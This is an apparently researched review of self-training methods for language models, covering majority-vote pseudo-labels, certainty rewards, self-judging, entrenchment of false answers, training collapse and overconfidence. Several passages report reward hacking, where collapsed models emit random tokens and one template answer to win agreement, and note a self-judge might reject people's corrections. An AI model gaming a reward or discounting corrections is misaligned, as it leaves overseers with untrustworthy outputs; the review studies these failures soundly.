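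Multiple-choice questions make it especially easy for bad reasoning to pass a filter that checks only the final answer. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever it reasons soundly, which is half the time, and otherwise guesses at random. With two options, a third of the answers that pass the filter will come from bad reasoning. That share falls to a sixth with five options, and to about 0.1% with 1,000 possible answers, as in the American mathematics competition AIME.

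Unsound reasoning is often more likely than a random guess to reach the right answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on answer correctness and had four people examine its solutions to competition problems. They sorted the right answers with unsound reasoning into six types. The most common was performing an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. Some were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others, which they call "miracle steps", a derivation that wasn't leading to the right answer suddenly produced it.

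Miracle steps may come from memory. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning. The right answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its reasoning had been unsound in other ways. The model had probably seen some of the answers in pre-training. If so, the written reasoning contributed little to those answers, but the reward still reinforced that reasoning.

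Stronger models also reason unsoundly. Mang and colleagues gave 32 problems to leading models of 2025 and found unsound reasoning in 14% of cases for GPT-5, the lowest rate, and 48% for o4-mini, the highest. These are not general rates, because they had picked problems on which every right answer from their small model was unsound. The o4-mini result also calls for some caution about its verdicts on Llama's reasoning, although checking a solution is usually easier than producing one.

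Miracle steps fell by 71% when the reward was based on a second model's score of the reasoning, using a list of criteria for each problem, instead of on the answer alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, so this method brings in much more outside information than a gold label does, and Gemini's mistakes can enter too.

### Letting the majority decide

Gold labels are expensive to produce, and some questions have none. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, therefore used the majority vote among the model's own answers as a pseudo-label. Their method, self-consistency distillation, samples 32 pieces of reasoning for each question and fine-tunes the model on all those that reach the most frequent answer.

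In one example, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four main courses at $20 each, then tips 20%. Two of three sampled solutions add the dishes to get $90, then add the tip to get $108. The third calculates the tip on $80 and leaves out the appetizer, arriving at $96. The method keeps the two solutions that reach the majority answer of $108 and discards the third. With PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, the method raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from 74.4% to 82.1%, with a majority vote at test time in both cases.

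People supply the questions and a few worked examples, but they don't tell the model which of its answers are right. If two of the three solutions had left out the appetizer, the model would have trained on $96 as the answer. Huang and colleagues accept this risk because, on their mathematics problems, wrong answers that won the vote tended to win with fewer votes. A wrong answer that wins with 12 of the 32 samples adds 12 pieces of reasoning to the training data, compared with 30 for a right answer that wins with 30. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced this kind of voting, similarly treats low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

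The vote protects against occasional slips much better than against false beliefs. If the model gives the school rule's false answer to a question like the Python rounding problem 61% of the time, and the right answer otherwise, the false answer wins 70% of votes among 5 samples. It wins 90% of votes among 33 samples and about 96% among 65.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, put this into a formula for questions with two possible answers. Let *B* be 1 if the model's more probable answer is false and 0 if it is true. Let *V* be the chance that a vote among a limited number of samples picks the less probable answer. The chance of a false pseudo-label is then

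*B* + (1 − 2*B*)*V*.

Drawing more samples shrinks *V* towards zero and leaves *B* unchanged. In the rounding example, *B* is 1 and *V* is 10% with 33 samples, which gives 90%. The model's own answers generally can't be used to detect that *B* is 1, because a large majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

Arbitrary errors can also enter the training data. If a model guesses an obscure birthday 32 times, a wrong date may come up two or three times and be the most common answer. Huang and colleagues' method would then train the model on that date, which could lead it to start repeating the error consistently.

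### Voting during reinforcement learning

Distillation of this kind usually takes one round or a few. In 2025, researchers began to use the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the pseudo-labels change as the model changes. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this on the test questions themselves, without using their gold labels. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and a program finds the most frequent answer. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The program then trains the model on 32 of the 64 responses and later repeats the process with the updated model.

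This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a very similar method called Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). For each batch of 16 questions, SRT generates 32 responses per question and uses them for both the vote and the training. Early in training, it did about as well as reinforcement learning with gold labels. But SRT rewards agreement, so a model could earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. This flaw matters more as training continues.

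Like distillation, these methods use questions and a way to tell whether two answers match, and they can accept a wrong majority answer. Reinforcement learning also trains directly on the minority answers. If 40 of 64 responses to the restaurant question gave the wrong answer, $96, and 20 gave the correct answer, $108, the correct responses would get no reward. Because these algorithms compare each response's reward with the average, training would then make the correct reasoning less probable.

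Researchers were still developing majority-vote rewards in 2026. *TTVS* (2026) uses the same reward as TTRL, while several other methods are meant to make the votes more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if it meets strict criteria for consensus, and Wang and colleagues update the model more cautiously when the votes are scattered. These changes should help when the model is unsure, but a false belief that the model holds confidently would meet even the strictest criterion.

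Co-Reward, a method described in a review by He and colleagues, also takes a vote on a rephrased version of the question. This could expose errors that depend on the wording. But a false belief, as defined earlier, is consistent across wordings, so the same wrong answer would tend to win both votes.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards all the other answers, even though the majority may reflect a systematic bias. Keeping more of them gives the right answer some chance of a reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an external check by using tools to verify answers before the vote. This can overturn a popular false answer, but only if a tool can test it. One line of Python would settle the rounding problem, but no calculation will show when the Harrow Bridge opened.

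### Rewarding certainty

A model's certainty can serve as a reward even without a vote. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, measure it by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on one. If the probabilities of the possible tokens are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

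*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

If two possible next tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. The method averages the entropy over all the tokens in a response and uses the negative of that average as the reward, so the model gets a higher reward for responses it generated with more certainty.

This method needs only questions and, unlike voting, it works for long answers that a program cannot easily compare. It also improved performance in many tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 11% to 27% on the AIME problems, while training that rewarded only correct answer formatting brought it to 16%. On easier grade-school problems, its score of about 91% remained almost unchanged.

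But certainty about the next token is different from certainty about the answer. Once a model has written that the tip is $16 and the total is $80 + $16, it can be almost certain that the next number is 96. In the notation introduced earlier, P(a | q, r) is close to 1, although the reasoning *r* contains a mistake. A false early step can therefore lead to a very confident response and a high reward, even if most other samples would have reached $108. The reward separates true answers from false ones only to the extent that the model is less certain when it is wrong. The same is true of the other certainty rewards that He and colleagues list, including the probability of the whole response and the gap between the two most probable tokens.

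### The model as its own judge

A model can also assess its own reasoning. Jang and colleagues designed a method called CORE-PO that uses this to catch false steps behind right answers. The model writes five responses to each question and is then asked whether the reasoning in each is correct. The probability it gives to "true" is the reasoning score, which is multiplied by a similar score for the answer. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses more probable than the lower-scoring ones.

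Self-judging needs no gold labels, but the model may recognise mistakes that it would still sometimes make. In the main experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the share of right answers on ARC-Challenge rose from 84.5% to 87.5%, and the share of correct reasoning rose from 79.2% to 81.5%. Self-judging also helped when added to gold labels. When the reward for right answers depended on the model's confidence in its reasoning, 81.9% of the reasoning was correct, compared with 73.6% when it did not.

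Errors are most likely to pass the filter when the judge shares them with the model that wrote the answer. For example, a model that has learned that water boils at 32°F may write that claim and then approve it. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are false and that a judge approves 90% of the true ones. If the judge's errors are independent of the writer's and it approves only 2 of the false answers, about 3% of the approved answers are false. If it shares the misconceptions behind most of the false answers and approves 15 of them, the figure is 17%, only slightly below the 20% before filtering.

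The figures from Jang and colleagues suggest their judge was lenient. After training, the model gave its reasoning on ARC-Challenge an average score of 0.95, although o4-mini found only 81.5% of it correct. Even if all the correct reasoning had received a perfect score, the faulty reasoning would still have averaged about 0.7. Jang and colleagues warn that overconfident scores could reinforce incorrect reasoning.

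A model acting as judge may also favour its own work for reasons unrelated to any particular mistaken belief. This preference could do the most damage in a training loop where the model chooses between its own answers and people's corrections, because it might reject the corrections. In CORE-PO, all five candidates come from the same model, so a general preference for its own work would raise every score without changing the ranking. A preference for its most typical writing would do more harm there, because it would favour the model's habitual answers, including the false ones.

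## Why can a wrong answer grow more probable with each round?

If a vote or a judge shares the model's mistakes, some of them get into the training data. In a self-training loop this can happen in every round, and each round starts from the model the previous one produced. If a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more probable, and so more likely to win the next vote. This effect requires selection, because a model trained on an unselected sample of its own answers would on average keep the same probabilities. He and colleagues derived how quickly selection by majority vote changes these probabilities.

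### How the odds grow

Their derivation uses TTRL's reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. It also subtracts a penalty for changing the model's probabilities too much. The penalty is a constant, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the majority answer to a question has probability *p* before a round of training, the ideal update gives it the new probability *x* that maximises

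*x* − β[*x* ln(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*))].

The first term is the average reward, and the rest is the penalty. The expression is largest where its slope is zero, and there

ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + 1/β.

The ideal update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer, relative to all other answers combined, by exp(1/β), whether or not the majority answer is true.

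For example, suppose exp(1/β) is 1.5 and a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the wrong one 55% of the time. If the wrong answer wins every vote, its probability grows as follows.

| Rounds of training | Odds of the wrong answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 9.3 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 70 | 99% | 1% |

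After ten rounds, a batch of 32 samples has only about a one in three chance of containing the right answer. When every sample agrees, every response gets the same reward, so training on that question stops. The model then keeps its answer unless training on other questions changes it.

The ideal update raises the probability of every piece of reasoning that ends in the majority answer by the same factor, whether that reasoning is a careful derivation or a lucky mistake. It therefore does not improve the reasoning behind an answer.

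Higher odds should also make the wrong answer harder to overturn. If each corrective note halves the odds, as in the Harrow Bridge example, overturning the answer takes one note before training and seven after ten rounds. This increase comes from the odds alone, since the calculation assumes that the model still responds to each note as much as it did before.

### What the theorem assumes

He and colleagues prove that if such rounds continue, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1, assuming that the same answer wins every vote and that training makes effective progress in every round. When that probability is close to 1, each ideal round multiplies the combined probability of all other answers by exp(−1/β), which in the example removes a third of it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated that training on majority votes drives the model's most probable answer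 towards certainty, whether it is true or false.

The first assumption can fail when two answers are close and there are few votes. The right answer in the example has a probability of 45%, and with 15 votes it wins the first vote 35% of the time. That win cuts the odds of the wrong answer from 1.2 to 0.8, so the right answer takes the lead and will probably win the next vote too. If we follow the ideal updates with 15 votes in each round, the wrong answer ends up with nearly all the probability about 73% of the time, and the right answer does about 27% of the time. On closely balanced questions, luck in the first few rounds can therefore decide which answer the model settles on.

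In the main statement of the theorem, the second assumption is only that the majority answer gains probability in every round. This is too weak, because an answer that starts at 55% and gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on would rise in every round and never pass 75%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger version, which requires each round to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal update.

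The derivation also assumes that each round measures the penalty from the latest model. If the trainers measured it from the original model instead, the factor of 1.5 would apply only once, and the wrong answer would stop at 65%. In practice, this rarely provides much protection. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their method, SRT, which would let the odds grow by a factor of exp(1,000), and He and colleagues left the penalty out of their default settings. When the penalty is this small or absent, the speed of training depends on things like the learning rate, so the 1.5 in the example is not an estimate for any actual system.

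To test the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 votes at each step. The majority answers, meaning the most frequent ones even if they fell short of half, started with between 7% and 15% of the samples. After 50 steps, the same answers still led, with between 98.5% and 99.8%.

The growth was less regular than in the ideal case. On the problem with the lowest starting share, the odds grew by an average of about 14% per step over the first nine steps, 33% over the next ten and 11% over the last thirty. The experiment supports the predicted direction and end point, but not a constant multiplier. It was also a favourable test of the first assumption. It used 1,024 votes, instead of the eight that He and colleagues normally used, which left little room for luck, and there were no other problems in training to interfere.

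### When more votes make things worse

An obvious response to a wrong label is to take more votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much this helps. If each sample is right with probability *p*, there are two possible answers and the number of votes *N* is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where *k* runs from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*, and C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* votes are right. The *Guide* applies the formula to cases where *p* is above one half, in which the result approaches 1 as votes increase. Below one half, it approaches 0.

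| Number of votes | Majority is right if each sample is right 40% of the time | Majority is right if each sample is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

If a model gets a question right 40% of the time, a single sample is more likely to be right than a vote among 15 samples, and a vote among 101 is almost always wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that when a question has two possible answers and the model's accuracy on it is below one half, the probability of a false label approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of votes increases.

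The threshold of one half applies only when there are two possible answers. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, consider more than two. The outcome then depends on the lead, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. If the lead is positive, the chance of a false label falls exponentially with the number of votes, and faster when the lead is larger.

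A right answer with a 40% probability would therefore usually win the vote against six wrong answers at 10% each, but would usually lose to a single wrong answer at 45%. More votes would make the right answer more likely to win in the first case and less likely in the second. Arbitrary errors tend to spread over many answers, while a false belief concentrates them on one.

Vakada and colleagues measured the effect of extra votes on a batch of 64 problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The share of correct labels rose steadily as the number of votes increased to 64, and it was higher on problems where the samples agreed more. But this share is an average over the batch, so it would rise even if extra votes made the label worse on some problems, provided the model's most likely answer was correct on most of the batch.

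### Training on one problem at a time

The derivation suggests that training should mostly strengthen whatever answer the model already prefers. He and colleagues tested this on 25 random problems from MATH-500. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on each problem separately for 100 passes, sampling eight responses in each. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always takes the most probable next token.

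On 22 of the 25 problems, training only made the model more confident in the answer it started with, whether that was right or wrong. The greedy answer changed on the other three, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

The reward in this experiment was the average log probability of a response's tokens, not a majority vote, so it favoured the responses that the model had generated with most certainty. This may explain the three exceptions. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, can lead the model into a poor line of reasoning early, while the sampled response with the highest average probability follows a different line and ends correctly. On the two problems that training corrected, the response with the highest reward was usually right from early on, even though the greedy answer was wrong. On the problem that got worse, the response with the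 highest reward alternated between right and wrong.

A second experiment bears more directly on entrenchment, because it did use votes and began with wrong ones. He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem in a large training set and chose 32 problems on which a wrong answer had generally won with more than 40% of the samples. They then trained the same small model on these problems, using new votes among eight responses. In a few early steps, the vote produced the right answer on one or two of the problems. After about 100 steps, it no longer produced the right answer on any of them, while agreement among the responses kept rising. The model's scores on other problems still improved.

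This is the most direct evidence here that self-training can entrench false answers in the sense of making them more probable. It provides little evidence about the other two senses. It also doesn't show that the answers were false beliefs before training, since a model can favour a wrong answer to one competition problem without asserting it in other wordings or using it in related tasks.

### What happens in long runs

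Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SRT on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the original model's test accuracy with each training set. With two of the training sets, its peak accuracy was about the same as that of training with gold labels.

The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 difficult problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as with gold labels, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on gold labels kept improving. At the same point, the model's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the original model both rose sharply. A similar collapse occurred on one of the easier sets when training continued for more than two passes.

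He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They compared five rewards that need no gold labels: the majority vote and four measures of the model's certainty. They also varied four training settings, including the number of responses per problem and the strength of the KL penalty. Nearly all the settings eventually led to a decline. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

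The five rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined most slowly with the majority vote and with self-certainty, a reward that measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. Rewarding a response's total probability led to very short responses, because each additional token lowers the total. The two rewards based on average entropy led to repetitive text, because a model can predict a repeated phrase with high certainty, which lowers the average.

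Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a similar decline in their paper *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions under a majority-vote reward, then collapsed after 500 steps. In their experiments, only models with extra mathematical pre-training improved under this reward without collapsing. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline under majority voting for three Qwen models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. All these models are small, and it isn't clear how long the best models of 2026 could train this way before declining.

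He and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to the sharpening that their theorem describes, but the theorem explains the rise better than the fall. If the model settled on the answer it initially found most probable for every question, accuracy would converge to the share of questions on which that answer was right. For example, suppose a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each, and gives the right answer a probability of 55% on 60 of them and 45% on the other 40. Its average accuracy starts at 51%. Pure sharpening would raise accuracy to 60% and keep it there, while the wrong answers to the other 40 questions became almost certain.

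A collapse requires more than sharpening, because the model must start getting questions wrong that it used to get right. He and colleagues measured how often the self-assigned reward agreed with the reward that gold labels would have given. With settings that speed up the process, agreement fell below 1% for all seven models they tested, after between 14 and 195 steps. Sharpening alone could cause this only if nearly all the original majority answers were wrong. The assumption that the same answer wins every vote must therefore have failed on many questions. The theorem treats each question in isolation, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one can change the answer to another.

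Experiments with training sets of different sizes support this explanation. He and colleagues trained the model for the same number of steps on each set. It stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, its responses soon agreed almost completely, but after 600 steps its KL divergence from the original model was about half that with 512 problems.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest a reason. On a test of 30 problems, the model soon settled on an answer to each and then had little left to learn from the rewards. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the model's responses disagree, so training continues to reward any general method of making them agree.

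### Falling label accuracy in R-Zero

In the loops described so far, people supplied the questions. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model generates those too. R-Zero starts with two copies of one model. The "Challenger" writes mathematics problems and earns the most reward when the other copy, the "Solver", gives its most frequent answer about half the time. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. R-Zero keeps only the problems where three to seven of the ten answers match the label, trains the Solver on them, and repeats the cycle.

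The news site VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of these pseudo-labels, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first iteration to 63% in the third. It attributes the decline to the Challenger's reward, which pushes it to write harder problems as the Solver improves. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the Solver got worse.

At first, the benchmark scores support the more innocent reading. The 4-billion-parameter Solver's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 over the first three iterations, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. Its highest score came when about a third of its latest labels were wrong. Smaller models peaked earlier, and Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that larger size delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

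A test of whether the loop was damaging the Solver's judgement would compare label accuracy on the same questions over time. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) comes closer to this with EasyRL, a method that draws on a pool of unlabelled questions. Label accuracy on that pool rose over three iterations. EasyRL selects its training data differently from R-Zero, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of harder questions. But the result shows that label accuracy need not fall when a model trains on its own labels.

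R-Zero's filter has mixed effects on false beliefs. It excludes any question on which eight or more answers agree, so the Solver does not train on errors it already makes that consistently. But it also excludes the questions on which the vote is likely to be most reliable. The remaining labels often depend on a lead of one or two answers, and a few of them could start the kind of lucky run described above.

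### A false belief or an exploited reward?

Shafayat and colleagues found that after their model collapsed, it wrote a string of essentially random tokens and then the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. They call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

On any single question, this could look like an entrenched false belief. If the template answer is 0, the model now answers 0 to 7 × 8 in nearly every sample, where it may once have answered 56. By the usual measures, the false answer has become more probable and the model more confident in it.

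But a template answer hardly depends on the question, so it is not a false belief. A model that answers 0 both to "What is 7 × 9?" and to "How many days are in a week?" does not hold a false belief about multiplication. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their science experiment, where the collapsing model converged towards a single output, which maximised agreement.

When a particular error becomes entrenched, training raises the probability of an answer the model already favoured on that question. A template answer, by contrast, may have had almost no probability on most questions before training. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two by recording the answers to each question before and after training, and by checking whether the same final answer appears on unrelated questions.

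The term "reward hacking" can hide this difference. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* uses the term whenever training drives the model towards a false answer that is already its most probable one, which would include a model that becomes certain the Harrow Bridge opened in 1913. Shafayat and colleagues use it mainly for the later collapse. In both cases the reward rises but accuracy doesn't improve, but only the first can be described as rehearsing a false belief.

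Shafayat and colleagues also took the majority votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed throughout training. Performance was similar to SRT's, and training was much more stable. The fixed labels included the original model's wrong majority answers, so training still rewarded those errors. But it no longer rewarded the model for giving every question the same answer, because the labels didn't change to match. The collapse therefore seems to have come mainly from labels that changed with the model, not from the false labels present at the start.

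Fixed labels do not prevent every kind of collapse. He and colleagues generated eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, then updated the model 1,024 times using rewards from that one round of voting. Agreement reached 100%, but accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. Updating a model so many times on old responses is much harsher than normal training.

Some cases could be either a template or a false belief. Vakada and colleagues trained a model that can read images, and it came to answer 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between people, while still giving varied answers to other questions. The model may have learned a template for this one type of question, or it may have come to treat the people in each picture as the same age. Asking it which person is older would help distinguish the two explanations.

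## Does the model become surer of its mistakes?

In the collapses described so far, training rewarded a model for agreeing with itself. If a model trains on a fair sample of its own answers, with no vote and no reward, theory suggests that it should not become more confident on average. In practice it often does, and two ordinary details of the training setup seem to be responsible. Whether the model also becomes overconfident depends on how its accuracy changes.

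### Training without selection

Suppose that a model with parameters θ gives the answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*). Training on *y* shifts the parameters along the gradient ∇ log *p*(*y*), the direction that raises the log probability of *y* fastest. If the training answers are exact samples from the model, the average shift is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.

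The first step works because ∇ log *p* equals ∇*p* divided by *p*, and the last because probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose a model outputs 1913 (false) as the Harrow Bridge's opening year 70% of the time and 1931 (true) 30% of the time. Training on a sample of 1913 raises the log odds of the false date by an amount proportional to 0.3, and training on a sample of 1931 lowers them by an amount proportional to 0.7. The smaller increase happens 70% of the time and the larger decrease 30% of the time, so they cancel on average, and the false date gains no advantage from being the more common answer.

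Sumit and colleagues use this argument to show that sharpening is not inherent in self-training. They note that the argument covers only the average update. With one sampled answer per question, some false answers will gain probability by chance and others will lose it, and the optimiser adds more noise. The argument also assumes that the samples come from the current model and are unfiltered. Training on the same answers twice violates the first assumption, and selecting answers by majority vote violates the second.

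### Five rounds with a small model

Sumit and colleagues ran a self-training loop on Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode switched off. In each round, the model gave short answers to the same 3,000 trivia and search questions, then trained on all its answers, right or wrong, for two passes. After five rounds, they tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge benchmark. They repeated the procedure three times with different random seeds.

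They read the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the option letters, after correcting for any general preference for one letter. The original model was already overconfident by this measure, with an average confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3%. They therefore calibrated it by dividing its logits by a temperature of about 10.5, fitted on half of the test questions. They then applied the same temperature to the trained model on the other half and recorded how far its average confidence exceeded its accuracy.

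| Measure | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, using the original temperature | about 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers | 0.867 | 0.800 |

Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, and the change in AUROC was within the noise in every run. But the model became more confident, and its confidence ended about five percentage points above its accuracy. Since it ranked its answers about as well as before, this was mostly a change in confidence temperature, which made the model surer of both its right and wrong answers.

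The last row shows that errors also became more common among the model's most confident answers. Of the 120 answers in the most confident fifth, 16 were wrong before training and an average of 24 were wrong afterwards. AUROC hardly reflects this because it gives equal weight to every pair of a right and a wrong answer, wherever they fall in the ranking. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the fall was larger than chance would explain in all three runs. This matters because users are most likely to act without checking when the model seems most certain.

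The experiment is useful because it isolates the effect of training on a model's own answers, but it does not directly test self-generated reasoning. The training answers had at most 32 tokens and contained no step-by-step text. The main results come from one small model, and confidence in option letters may behave differently from confidence in open-ended answers. Sumit and colleagues first hypothesized that calibration would deteriorate in an earlier round than accuracy, but only one of the three runs supported this. They drew the distinction between temperature and discrimination after seeing the data.

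### Two passes and a truncated sampler

The loop departed from the zero-gradient argument in two ways. First, it made a second pass over the sampled answers. By then the model had already moved towards the answer it happened to sample, so training on it again pulled the model further towards that single answer instead of towards its own spread of answers.

The second was top-p sampling, a common setting that, at a threshold of 95%, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and drops the rest. If the model gives 1913 a probability of 96%, the sampler always produces 1913. Each training example then makes the false date slightly more likely, and the rare samples of 1931 that would have offset these increases never appear. In the experiment, the most likely token had at least 95% of the probability at 73% of steps in the original model and at 90% after five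 rounds. The sampler therefore discards more of the model's remaining uncertainty as the model becomes surer.

Sumit and colleagues removed each departure in turn and tracked the entropy of the answers the model generated for training.

| Training in each round | Entropy kept from one round to the next |
|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling (the standard loop) | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling (one run) | 85.6% |
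| Two passes on half of the answers, truncated sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling (one run) | 100.3% |

Under the standard loop, entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. With one pass over exact samples, it stayed flat, as expected. Repetition seems to matter more than truncation. Two passes over half of the answers sharpened the model more than one pass over all of them, even though the number of updates was the same, so the effect of repetition isn't just due to more training.

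The flat result comes from a single run. On the multiple-choice test, the same model ended up underconfident, with average confidence 7.3 points too low after the original rescaling. Keeping a model's uncertainty constant on the answers it generates may therefore not keep its confidence constant on a different kind of question.

Selecting answers by confidence instead made the model overconfident. When the loop kept only the more confident half of the model's answers, confidence ended 4.6 points too high, compared with 0.3 points too low when it kept a random half. This was also a single run, but the result is what one would expect from training on the least uncertain answers.

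### Why raw calibration error can mislead

Other researchers have looked for overconfidence by measuring expected calibration error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, write feedback on their own answers and revise them over several rounds. The models were Llama-2-7B and a version of Llama trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's output. Calibration error tended to rise with the number of rounds, and by the fifth round the most confident answers were less accurate than in the first.

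Most of this work prompted models without training them. It suggests that a model's own output can make it overconfident within a conversation, but gives little evidence of whether training makes the change permanent. Huang, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on a self-correction dataset from another research group. Calibration error fell for Llama-2 and rose for the reasoning model.

Calibration error can also rise because accuracy falls, even if confidence stays the same. With simple prompting, Llama-2's accuracy fell over the rounds. If a model stays 90% confident while its accuracy drops from 45% to 40%, its calibration error grows by 0.05. The drop is still bad for users, but it is a different problem from rising confidence.

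Raw calibration error can also fall when training has a bad effect on confidence. In one version of their loop, Sumit and colleagues replaced half of the model's answers with reference answers from the dataset. Raw error fell by 0.072, but the original model was so overconfident that anything that made it less sure would have lowered the error. Measured from a calibrated start, the same training left the model 19 points underconfident. The standard loop raised raw error by only 0.015, because a model already 96% confident has little room to become surer.

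Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that calibration error can also fall simply because accuracy rises. They therefore also report positive calibration error, which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. This separates overconfidence from underconfidence, but it still depends on the model's accuracy.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

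Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the main question in *EpiCaR*. They trained six models on competition mathematics using three rounds of STaR, a method that keeps a model's reasoning only when its answer matches the gold label. After each solution, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. Each cell below gives the value before and after training.

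| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% → 3.5% | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.525 → 0.491 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% → 7.4% | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.555 → 0.562 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% → 13.5% | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.544 → 0.570 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.408 → 0.430 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.676 → 0.765 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.727 → 0.710 |

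Yeom and colleagues found that training only on successful reasoning sharply raised calibration error in one of six models, Qwen-3-4B, and changed it little in the other five. Even in Qwen-3-4B, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. These results are much more mixed than the substantial harm to calibration that the paper describes. The Llama models are a weak test, because their accuracy hardly changed and there was little sign that the training had affected them.

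On easier grade-school problems, which were not in the training data, the same Qwen-3-4B model's calibration error fell from 0.364 to 0.099. The model was already right 85% of the time on these problems, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.15 of the original error, and the rest must have been underconfidence. A general rise in confidence would explain both results, since it would reduce calibration error where the model had been underconfident and could increase it on the harder problems.

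The rise in confidence is clearer with reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for correct answers and tested it on the 2024 AIME problems. The model wrote out its solutions with Qwen's "thinking" mode off. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, and its positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though accuracy improved. The rewards came from gold labels, so a model can become overconfident without training on any false answers.

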